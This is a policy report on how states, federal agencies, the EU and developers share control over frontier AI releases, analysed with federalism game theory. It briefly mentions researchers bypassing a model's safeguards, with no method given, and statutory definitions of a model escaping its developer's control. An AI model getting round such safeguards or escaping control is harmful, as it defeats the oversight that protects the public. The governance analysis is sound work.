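# How stable is divided authority over frontier AI? National, regional and developer-level control of model releases

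## Who decides whether a frontier model is released

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Only a few companies train such models, and no single authority decides when the public may use one. In the United States, the company, federal agencies and a growing number of states share the decision. The European Union has its own office for this, and China divides the work between its central government and its provinces. Older federations have long faced two recurring worries about divided authority, that the central government will absorb its members' powers or that the members will drift apart. The division of authority over AI is only a few years old and could still develop in either direction.

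Three powers affect a model's release. A body has rule-setting power if it can write binding requirements, inspection power if it can examine the inside of a model or the company that built it, and stopping power if it can prevent or end a release. Bodies at four tiers hold these powers: supranational, national, state or provincial, and developer (the company that trains the model).

People call both California and the EU "regional" authorities, but federal law can override California's statutes, while EU law overrides the laws of its member nations. Moving a power to the regional level therefore shifts it down a tier in the United States and up a tier in Europe.

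### One model on its way to release

Suppose that in spring 2027 a San Francisco company with revenue of $2 billion a year finishes a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and wants to sell access worldwide. The original training run took 8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to its uses, took another 4 × 10^25.

Those figures determine which laws apply, because legislators define the frontier by a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a model falls under the law. California's SB 53, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 and includes fine-tuning in the total. The model used 1.2 × 10^26 in total, so it is covered, although the first run alone would have left it below the threshold. New York and Illinois use the same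 number, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026). The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but Mondaq reports projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, the state laws will cover many more models without being amended.

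The main attraction of a compute threshold is that a company can do this sum before it starts training. The drawback is that the number of operations measures training effort rather than danger. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses a test of ability instead. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" with the help of a classified benchmark of hacking skill. The San Francisco company can guess that its model qualifies, but it has no public definition to check. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same official both sets the standard and judges which models meet it.

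The company that develops a model makes the first decision about releasing it. Its published safety framework sets out which risks its staff test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. The company can also release a model with different safeguards for different users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms in June 2026. Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, went to the general public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

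The developer therefore holds all three powers over its own model. Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California has since given them some legal force. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, which it still writes itself, and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a firm with $2 billion in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.05% of revenue.

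Federal testers can examine the model next if the company agrees, but these voluntary arrangements don't let them bind the company or hold the model back. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can assess the model's underlying capabilities. Executive Order 14409 adds a voluntary window of up to 30 days in which the government can examine a covered model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage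 if major developers decline to take part. The White House settled the details in August but had not published them as of 10 September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

One part of a government can restrict a model that another part has approved. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company received an order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cites people close to the matter who said that agencies within the department had tested Fable and approved it for launch days before its release.

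The government never announced the legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence. The department had sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. Section 3(c) of the executive order was probably no obstacle, because it limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves departments' existing legal authority. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. For Anthropic, the episode means that the government can stop a model even after federal testers have found no problems with it.

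The states' requirements apply at launch. In California, the company must publish a transparency report, with a summary of its risk assessments, before or when it deploys the model. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's takes effect the same day, but most of its duties do not begin until 2028, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026). A company could not avoid these laws by leaving California, because all three apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. The states therefore have the legal power to set rules, but they have less power to inspect. California's officials see the documents and incident reports that the company sends them, and Illinois will add audits by independent third parties. California's law, SB 53, provides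 for penalties after a violation but does not give the state power to block a release.

In the United States, different bodies hold the three powers. The states write binding rules but cannot veto a release. The Commerce Department can stop a model but has published no general rule about when it will. The office that examines models most closely needs the company's consent to do so.

The EU concentrates its powers over general-purpose AI models in the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. Since 2 August 2026 the office has had legal authority to request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, as Help Net Security reports in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the corrective steps can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. But a company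 does not need the office's permission before launching a model, and a model withdrawn from the EU market would in principle remain on sale elsewhere.

### Why a company counts as a tier

A tier of authority here means a level at which someone makes decisions about a model, and the developer makes the earliest one. A company may seem an odd fit for the term, because nobody elects it, it can bind only itself and its customers, and it profits from the releases it ought to restrain. But the developer holds the model and most of the information about it. Even the law leaves it some control over what outsiders learn. For example, large developers must send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

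The June order is good evidence of how much a government depends on the developer even when it gives commands. Commerce barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government's concern came from a report by researchers at another company, Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then ran the comparison that, by its account, showed weaker models could find the same software flaws. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISI tested the result. Anthropic's account deserves some discount because the company had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. Still, to manage without developers, a government would need its own staff who could do this work.

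On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on audits and board oversight, which the president described as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In December signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord leaves much of the inspection to the developers and the auditors they pay.

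### Stability, centralisation and fragmentation

A division of authority is stable if it lasts because each tier does better by respecting it than by breaking it, and if it survives a shock. A lack of change is weak evidence of stability. New York's law has no track record yet, and state laws survive as long as Congress fails to agree on a federal statute, whether or not federal officials think the split is worth keeping.

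A division of authority can also remain stable while its procedures change substantially. An equivalence clause in SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. A developer that chose the federal route and then broke the federal rule would still be violating California law, so the state would keep its authority over incident reporting even though the procedure was federal.

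Centralisation means that one or more of the three powers moves to a higher or single authority, so another tier must lose some authority. A federal statute that barred states from writing safety rules would count, and so would a duty to obtain federal clearance before release, since developers could no longer launch on their own judgement. More CAISI tests would not count as long as companies can refuse them. CNA described a plan in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* for three senior officials of CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, to leave the Commerce Department for the White House. This would not count either, because it rearranges the national tier and takes nothing from the states or the developers.

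The June order is harder to classify. On 12 June it seemed to centralise the power to stop a release. Commerce had withdrawn it by 30 June, but in the meantime Anthropic had promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. Divided authority will have survived the order if developers put later frontier models on sale without asking Commerce first. If they start waiting for its approval, power will have shifted to Commerce despite section 3(c).

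Fragmentation is the growth of separate authorities whose requirements differ or conflict, with no one able to reconcile them. Different requirements alone do not amount to fragmentation. California allows 15 days for reporting most critical safety incidents and New York allows 72 hours, as Pozza and colleagues note, but a company that reports everything within 72 hours can meet both deadlines. According to Mondaq, the core duties in the three states are close enough for a single compliance programme. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, gave a more troubling example at a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He cited online-safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. A company may be unable to comply with both requirements. If no court,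 legislature or agency can settle which one prevails, the system has fragmented.

Some variety among state laws is worth the difficulties it creates. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, called the states "laboratories of democracy". *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) makes a similar argument using polycentric theory, which studies systems with many centres of decision. It argues that diverse institutions leave room for experiment and that their overlap provides a backup. Illinois's audits will be a fair test of this argument. The variety will have been useful if auditors find problems that California's reports miss and other states copy the requirement. But it will have led to fragmentation if every state ends up demanding its own auditor and the states' standards contradict each other.

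### Floors and ceilings

The usual American remedy for clashing state laws is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. States can preempt local law in much the same way. California's SB 53 gives way to federal law, but it overrides local rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. How much state law a federal law displaces depends on whether Congress writes it as a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not.

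Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and one state already required them to report within 24. If the federal rule were a ceiling, states could not set a stricter deadline, so the 24-hour rule would no longer apply and developers would have 72 hours everywhere. If it were a floor, states could set a stricter deadline but not a looser one. The 24-hour rule would still apply in that state, and the 72-hour rule would apply in the others, including any that used to allow 15 days. If Congress wrote no preemption clause, courts could still set aside a state law that directly conflicted with the federal one. They would probably find no conflict here, since a developer that reports within 24 hours obeys both laws.

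Congress now has to decide whether states can add to federal rules for AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, released an outline that would instead set a federal minimum that states could exceed (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

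*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) raises a difficulty with a federal floor, which is that someone has to decide whether a state law is "more protective". The comparison is easy when the two laws differ only in their deadlines for the same report. But if a state required notice within 24 hours only when someone had died, while the federal rule allowed 72 hours but also covered near misses, neither would be plainly stricter. The court or federal agency that made the comparison would then hold much of the power that a floor leaves to the states on paper.

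## When divided authority holds, according to theories of federalism

A federal floor for AI rules would protect the states only as long as federal officials kept treating it as a floor. Constitutions have the same weakness. *Designing Federalism* (Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova, 2004) uses the old phrase "parchment barriers" for clauses that politicians have no reason of their own to obey. Since the 1960s, theorists of federalism have tried to work out when politicians do have their own reasons to obey such clauses.

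The political scientist William Riker described the central problem in 1964: the members of a federation want a central government that can supply what they cannot supply alone, such as defence, and can discipline members who fail to contribute their share, but a government with enough power to do this may also be able to take over the members' own affairs. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) argues that every federation has to keep its centre from overwhelming the members and keep the members from free-riding, which means enjoying the benefits of the union while others contribute. These aims conflict because tight limits on the centre also make it less able to stop free-riding.

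Under the Articles of Confederation, which preceded the constitution of 1787, the American central government was too weak. Congress could ask the states for money but could not make them pay, and they often didn't. James Madison blamed the drafters of the Articles for relying on the good faith and honour of the state legislatures, in a passage that the political scientist Jenna Bednar quotes with approval (Bednar 1997, in *Federalisms*).

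Oversight of AI offers similar chances to free-ride. If auditors working under Illinois law find a dangerous flaw in a model and the developer fixes it, people in all fifty states are safer. The other forty-nine states have paid nothing, so each has a reason to let Illinois do the work.

### When members can manage without a centre

Members of a union do not always need a central government. In the simplest case de Figueiredo and Weingast consider, each state in a group can pay 1 unit into a common fund in each of many rounds. The fund earns a return, say 10%, and all the states share the total equally, whether or not they paid. A state therefore does better in that round if it keeps its unit. The others deter it by threatening that if any state fails to pay, they will all stop paying for good.

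The threat works only if states care enough about later rounds. Economists measure this with a discount factor, the value today of 1 unit due next round. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and eleven states each owe 1 unit a round to a fund that earns a 10% return. A state that always pays gains 0.1 a round, which is worth 1 in total today. A state that skips a payment gets its share of the other ten states' payments and the return on them, 1.1 × 10 ÷ 11, which is also 1, but it gets nothing in later rounds. Eleven states can therefore just sustain cooperation. With a twelfth, cheating would be more profitable than paying, because one missing payment makes less difference to a larger fund. At a return of 8%, the limit drops to three states, and above about 11% there is no limit.

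These calculations assume that every state can see which others have contributed. When they can't, or when the gains are small and the members many, the threat against non-contributors fails and the states have a reason to appoint an enforcer. By this reasoning, three states with AI laws are more likely to coordinate on their own than fifty would be.

### How the centre and the members restrain each other

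Once there is a centre, each state starts the round by paying its unit, shirking, or leaving the union. Each shirker is detected with probability q. The centre then decides how much of the money to return to the states as public goods, and which states to fine. Shirking saves a state 1 but risks a fine f, so a state pays as long as the expected fine, q × f, is more than 1.

That deals with free-riding, but the centre now has a treasury and a power to fine, and so far nothing stops it from keeping the money. The states restrain it by threatening to end the arrangement. They leave if it ever delivers less than it promised, and they all stop paying if it fines a state that nobody has shown to be shirking. They need the second rule because the centre profits from every fine, deserved or not, and would fine everyone if there were only one round.

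An arrangement like this is self-enforcing, since no outsider has to make the parties keep to it, but it may not be generous to the states. Suppose each unit the centre spends on public goods is worth 1.25 to the state that receives it, and the discount factor is again 0.9. The centre can return as little as 0.8 of each unit, at which point a state breaks even. The most the states can get is 0.9, because a centre left with less than 0.1 of each unit would rather seize the whole fund once. Any split between those limits can last. A division of authority may therefore survive for decades while the centre keeps most of the gains, so its survival doesn't prove that the members are content with it.

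The final split depends partly on whether the states agree in advance on what counts as a breach. If one state would rebel at a return of 0.88 and another would accept 0.82, a centre that returns 0.82 may face only scattered protest. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo 2005), the published version of the model, treats a constitution as a coordinating device, a public statement of the line that the centre must not cross. Parchment barriers cannot hold officials back by themselves, but states can use them to decide when to act together.

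If leaving is hard, perhaps because the centre would send troops, the centre can also return less to the members without losing them. It takes most from the members that would find leaving hardest. This complicates the initial decision about how much power to give the centre, because a stronger central army improves defence but also makes secession harder. States that design their own union stop strengthening the centre once the extra risk outweighs the extra benefit. When the centre designs the union, as de Figueiredo and Weingast argue happened in modern China, it gives itself as much power as the states would have chosen, and sometimes more.

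### A worked example

The following game is this report's own illustration and is much simpler than the published models. A state loses 1 each round it complies with the union's rules. The centre detects a shirking state with probability q and fines it f, so states comply if q × f is at least 1.

A centre that keeps to its powers earns 2 a round. With a discount factor of 0.9, that income is worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20 today. A centre that encroaches uses its power to fine a state that has done nothing wrong, which brings in an extra f each round. After every round there is a probability p that the states punish it together, say by all withholding their contributions, and from then on it earns nothing. The expected value of encroaching is

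(2 + f) ÷ (1 − 0.9(1 − p)),

where 1 − p is the chance that the centre gets away with it for another round. Restraint pays if this comes to no more than 20.

With a fine of 4, the states comply if the centre catches at least one shirker in four. The centre restrains itself if 6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9p) is no more than 20, so p must be at least 0.22. With a fine of 8, the centre needs to catch only one shirker in eight, but p must be at least 0.44 for it to restrain itself.

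| Fine (f) | Least detection that makes states comply (q) | Least chance of joint punishment that restrains the centre (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

Doubling the fine halves the detection rate the union needs and doubles the joint resistance it needs. The fine also has an upper limit of 18, above which the centre gains by encroaching even if the states are certain to punish it after the first round. The lowest detection rate that deters shirking is 1 ÷ f, where f is the fine. A union that catches fewer than one shirker in 18 (about 5.6%) therefore cannot make up for it with a larger fine, because a fine large enough to deter the states would also let the centre gain by encroaching.

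Impatience makes restraint harder to sustain. If the discount factor falls to 0.8, perhaps because officials expect to leave office soon, a centre facing a fine of 4 restrains itself only if p is at least 0.5.

In the game, p is fixed, but a centre can lower it by choosing its targets. Huq and Clopton (2026), in *Agonistic Federalism*, describe how this happens in the United States. Voters increasingly choose state politicians by national party, so states that the president's party controls have little reason to defend the others. In 2025, after Maine let two transgender children compete in a sporting event, the Department of Agriculture cut off money for programmes that feed low-income children there. In the game's terms, the loss of funding was a fine, imposed over a dispute unrelated to food. Huq and Clopton have advised state and local governments, and they acknowledge that this part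 of their account concentrates on federal conduct. They still identify a serious weakness in the idea of joint punishment, which is that a centre that picks on one party's states may never face all the members at once.

Researchers writing in Washington Monthly (2025) urged governors and mayors to form mutual-aid partnerships and penalise the federal government when it fails to do its part, instead of making separate deals with the president or relying on lawsuits. In the game's terms, they want to raise p.

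### Why governments break the rules, and why retaliation is a poor remedy

Besides encroachment by the centre and shirking by the members, Bednar adds a third kind of misconduct, burden-shifting, in which one member pushes its burdens onto the others. All three could occur in AI oversight. The federal government would be encroaching if it took over incident reporting from the states without authority from Congress. A state would be shirking if it passed an audit law but hired nobody to enforce it. It would be burden-shifting if it attracted a developer with light rules and collected the taxes while people elsewhere bore most of the risk.

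Bednar attributes such conflicts to the structure of federations. Each government answers to its own voters, so even governments with identical aims gain by bending the rules while the others keep them. People often blame regional differences instead, but Bednar objects that these are usually the reason for having a federation in the first place. French- and German-speaking Swiss govern themselves together peacefully, while Bosnia's federation has struggled. Czechoslovakia broke up although, as Filippov and colleagues observe, its ethnic and economic conflicts were arguably milder than those of some federations that survived. Riker thought that citizens' loyalty to the union might hold it together, but Bednar replies that nobody has explained what creates this loyalty or why it fades.

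Divided authority is harder to sustain when governments cannot see what the others are doing. In Bednar's model, each government chooses how far to comply, from 0 to 1, and luck then affects the result. The others see how well the union performs, but they can't tell cheating from bad luck. She borrows a solution from economic research on cartels, whose members can't tell whether prices fell because a rival secretly overproduced or because demand was weak. The governments agree on a threshold, and if performance falls below it, they all stop cooperating for a fixed number of rounds and then start again. This can keep a union going, but the governments have to tolerate a little cheating, and they will sometimes punish one another when nobody has cheated.

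*The Safeguards of Federalism* (Bednar 2008) raises a more practical objection to retaliation. Retaliation hurts the government that carries it out, so it deters small breaches poorly. Suppose that Washington quietly took over one reporting duty from California, and California could respond only by ending all cooperation with federal testers. Both would lose useful information over a minor dispute, so California would probably let the breach pass. Washington could then take over more duties, one at a time. If California did respond, Washington might escalate.

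### Safeguards that cover for one another

Bednar proposes supplementing retaliation with milder institutions, which she calls safeguards. Schnabel (2017) summarizes them in *Committed to Coordination?*. Structural safeguards are features of the constitution, such as a list of federal powers, the division of the central government into branches, and state representation within it. The political safeguard is the party system, the popular safeguard is the electorate, and the judicial safeguard is the constitutional court.

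Structural safeguards work before a law is passed, because a bill that takes power from the states has to get through a legislature in which the states' representatives sit. These safeguards can weaken even if no one intends to weaken the states. For example, American state legislatures used to choose US senators, and now the voters do. The safeguards also do little when the executive acts without new legislation, as the Commerce Department did with its order to Anthropic in June.

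The political safeguard depends on politicians at different levels of government needing one another. A president who relies on governors to win elections will hesitate to strip them of power. Bednar (2001) argued in *Federalism, Judicial Independence, and the Power of Precedent* that this protection was inadequate and that federations needed independent courts. Huq and Clopton think the safeguard has now failed in the United States. Parties still connect the levels, but by giving state politicians a national cause to fight for.

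Voters can heavily penalize a government that oversteps its authority, but only if they roughly agree on where the boundaries lie. *An Identity-Based Theory of Federalism* (Bednar, 2008) argues that this agreement develops as people watch institutions dispute the boundaries and form their own opinions. Bednar expects voters to react to major breaches and leave minor ones to other institutions. Few voters are likely to have formed a settled view of whether Washington or Sacramento should inspect an AI model, so for now this safeguard is probably weak for AI.

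Courts can deal with smaller breaches, and they don't need all the states to act together. Twenty-two states, the District of Columbia and the governor of Kentucky challenged a federal funding freeze in January 2025, and a district court blocked it while the case continued. In March 2026 an appeals court upheld the ban on reissuing the freeze but threw out the part of the order that required agencies to pay money on grants and contracts already awarded. The states won this partial victory even though fewer than half of them had joined the suit. But it took more than a year, and a court order is useful only if the government obeys it, which Huq and Clopton no longer take for granted.

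Bednar (2008), in *Coverage*, argues that federations do best when their safeguards make up for one another's weaknesses. A court can stop a small encroachment that voters would never notice, and voters can punish a president who ignores the court. The court's ruling may also help voters by showing them publicly that the government has exceeded its authority. In the worked example, a respected court would raise p even if it could not fine anybody.

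More safeguards are not always better. *Redundancy* (Bednar 2008) points out that a safeguard can fail by reacting too often as well as too rarely. Adding another helps when breaches go unpunished. But if courts, voters and rival governments all punish harmless experiments, members may decide they would be better off outside the union.

Schnabel proposes another safeguard, the intergovernmental council, in which ministers from different governments meet regularly. Canada's provinces set one up in 2003 after more than a decade of complaints about federal encroachment. The federal government had broken a promise to consult them about its spending. Schnabel uses a database of 235 councils in eight countries to build measures of how firmly governments commit themselves, such as whether a council has a permanent secretariat and whether its decisions are hard to abandon. She expects councils that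 include the federal government to protect the members only if that government doesn't dominate them by organising and chairing the meetings. Her research note aims to set out concepts and data, so it supports the idea but doesn't properly test it.

### What moves authority up or down

A federation can remain stable while much power shifts between levels of government. Filippov and colleagues consider a federation stable if it adapts fairly peacefully and under its own rules. In 1902 the US national government raised 60 cents for every dollar raised by state and local governments. By the early 2000s it raised about as much as they did. Local governments, which had once raised more than Washington, now raised 40% as much. Revenue is only a rough measure of authority, but the shift was large and most of it happened gradually. Bednar (2009), in *The Robust Federation*, likewise treats the boundaries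 of authority as rules that move over time, so safeguards have to prevent abuse while allowing some change.

Economies of scale pull authority towards the centre, because a single well-equipped laboratory can test a model's hacking ability more cheaply than fifty state laboratories can. Spillovers do too. If a state lets a developer release a dangerous model, the harm may fall mostly on people elsewhere, so the state has too little reason to be careful. Schnabel notes that when governments depend on one another like this, the central government is tempted to impose a common solution instead of negotiating one.

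Crises can speed this up. *The Police Power and Federalism* describes a relentless expansion of federal regulatory power in the United States, especially since the New Deal, the federal response to the Depression. The euro area's governments moved supervision of their largest banks to the European Central Bank after a financial crisis. An emergency makes central action more valuable and can lower p, since few governors want to be seen obstructing a rescue. Riker thought that a foreign threat could even create a federation, because a strong state and a weak one unite when both fear an outsider more than they fear each other.

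Other forces disperse authority. People in different places want different things from government, and Filippov and colleagues note that minorities often demand autonomy in return for accepting central rule. Regulatory competition gives governments another reason to differ, since a state may loosen its rules to attract companies or tighten them to reassure residents. Competing for companies can drive standards down, although a state that sells to many customers elsewhere may lose business if it becomes known for lax rules.

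Huq and Clopton argue that when Congress fails to act, the pressure to act shifts to state legislatures, and that these legislatures increasingly take up national issues instead of local ones. Divided authority may therefore have little to do with local preferences. California might pass an AI law because its legislators want a national rule and cannot get one. The same national dispute can then lead both to many state laws and to a federal attempt to override them.

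These forces affect each of the three powers over AI differently. The case for centralisation is strongest for inspection that needs secret information or expensive expertise. It is weaker for rule-setting, at least where developers can meet several states' requirements with one programme. The power to stop a release has limited reach when a state holds it, because blocking a model in one state would do little about its availability everywhere else. But if a national authority blocked a model by mistake, everyone would lose access to it.

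### Overlapping authorities

Vincent and Elinor Ostrom favoured polycentric governance, in which people can create new, overlapping centres of decision to suit a problem. They rejected the idea that each task must have one proper level of government. *Rethinking federalism* stresses their view that people make federal institutions by choice and deliberation, and learn as they go. Vincent Ostrom thought that applying federalism only to the coexistence of state and national governments trivialised the idea. A polycentric system for AI could include auditors, insurers and professional bodies as well as governments.

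The worked example illustrates part of their case. With a fine of 4, deterrence requires catching 25% of violations, so an inspector who catches 15% cannot deter anyone. Two such inspectors working independently would catch about 28% between them, which is enough. Neither inspector needs a larger fine, so overlap can ease Riker's problem without increasing the danger of encroachment, which strengthening the centre cannot do.

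This result depends on the inspectors working independently. If both read the same summary from the developer, they will miss the same violations, and the second inspector adds nothing. Each may also make less effort, counting on the other. If each one's detection rate fell to 10%, together they would catch 19% of violations, and developers would again find it worthwhile to cheat. Overlap also increases false alarms. Two inspectors who each wrongly accuse 5% of honest companies would together accuse nearly 10%.

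A more political objection is that overlap blurs responsibility. If a model causes harm after a state auditor, a federal tester and the company's own staff have all reviewed it, each can blame the other two. Bednar notes that politicians at different levels compete for credit for popular policies and distance themselves from unpopular ones. Huq and Clopton add that blurred boundaries help an aggressive central government, because it can nearly always find a plausible legal reason to intervene. The objection seems strongest for stopping power, where someone has to decide quickly and answer for the decision. A second independent inspection, however, is often worth some confusion about who was supposed to find the problem.

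### How far this applies to developers

Bednar's definition of a federation requires territorial division, independence between the governments, and direct rule by each level. A developer has no territory, so it does not meet the first requirement. Filippov and colleagues ask whether a federation's members might instead be defined by occupation or language. But Riker's definition also includes a guarantee of each government's autonomy, which developers lack. The nearest thing they have is Executive Order 14409's disclaimer of mandatory licensing, which a president can revoke.

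However, the games apply to any players who benefit from an arrangement, can cheat on it, and expect to deal with one another again, whether or not they control territory. Developers and governments fit that description, with three complications.

The first complication is that developers can leave more easily than US states, which cannot secede without risking war. But moving a company's headquarters to another state achieves little unless the company also stops serving residents of the state it left. A company might be able to bear losing a small state's customers, but losing California's or the whole EU's might ruin it, so de Figueiredo and Weingast's reasoning about exit suggests that authorities with large markets can demand much more. Moving the whole business abroad is a larger threat, but it would take time, and the US government might use its export powers to obstruct it.

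Competition between developers makes compliance more expensive. Compliance always costs 1 in the game, but a company in a race may lose far more by delaying a release. A developer with $2 billion in annual revenue takes in about $5.5 million a day. If a new model would increase that by a fifth, each day's delay costs $1.1 million in sales, more than California's maximum penalty for one violation. Some of those sales would be delayed rather than lost, and the company could also face several penalties and damage to its reputation. But one such fine alone might not deter a company from taking a shortcut, even if the state were certain to discover it.

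Competition also weakens joint resistance to the government. When one state loses powers, others may worry that they are next. Developers may worry too, but they can also profit from a rival's loss. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, its rivals could sell to the customers left without a model. A single developer could retaliate by refusing voluntary federal tests, but this would hurt the government less if other developers kept cooperating. Developers are therefore likely to depend on courts more than states do, since a company can sue without persuading its rivals to join.

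In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, a shirker has a fixed probability of being detected. The hardest complication is that a developer can influence that probability by controlling information. Other companies have the skill to look for faults, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. But outsiders can study only what they can access, and they may have no access to a model that a company uses internally.

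If a developer can keep its chance of detection down to 5%, the fine must be at least 20 to make compliance the better choice. In the worked example, a centre powerful enough to impose that fine would gain from encroaching even if its members were certain to punish it after one round. Better access to models and the people who build them would raise the chance of detection, so such a large fine would not be needed.

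## California, New York and Illinois and their converging laws

If the theory of shared funds is right, three states should find it easier to coordinate than fifty would. California, New York and Illinois have coordinated without a central enforcer, mostly by copying one another's laws. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois's signed SB 315 that July. The three laws share their main definitions almost word for word, but they differ on how quickly a developer must report an incident and whether anyone outside the company must check its work.

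### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

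The amended RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as bill S. 8828, has the same definition. So does the engrossed text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois's threshold for property damage is therefore $1 billion, although at least one news report gives it as $1 million. The engrossed text predates the signed act, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same penalties and start dates for the signed version.

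| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 training operations, including fine-tuning | Same | Same |
| "Large" developers, with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
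| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
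| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

A frontier developer with lower revenue must still publish a short transparency report at launch and report critical safety incidents. But the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers. For example, a start-up with revenue of $300 million that trained a frontier model and hid a critical safety incident would break all three laws without risking the $1 million fine.

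Each large developer's framework must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous and the security of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. The California and New York requirements are nearly identical, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical. Developers must tell California how they "approach" each subject and tell New York "in detail" how they "handle" it. A regulator could treat this difference in wording as significant, but one detailed document should satisfy both states.

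New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but neither law lists grounds for rejecting a complete statement. The fine for operating without one is $1,000 a day, which would do little to deter a company that takes in $5.5 million a day.

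Illinois's law is the most demanding of the three because it requires audits. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and provide the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. However, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own framework, so a developer could pass with a framework that requires little.

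### How the texts came to match

New York's legislature first passed a different bill in June 2025. It applied only to models that had also cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back, according to Ha (2025) in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*.

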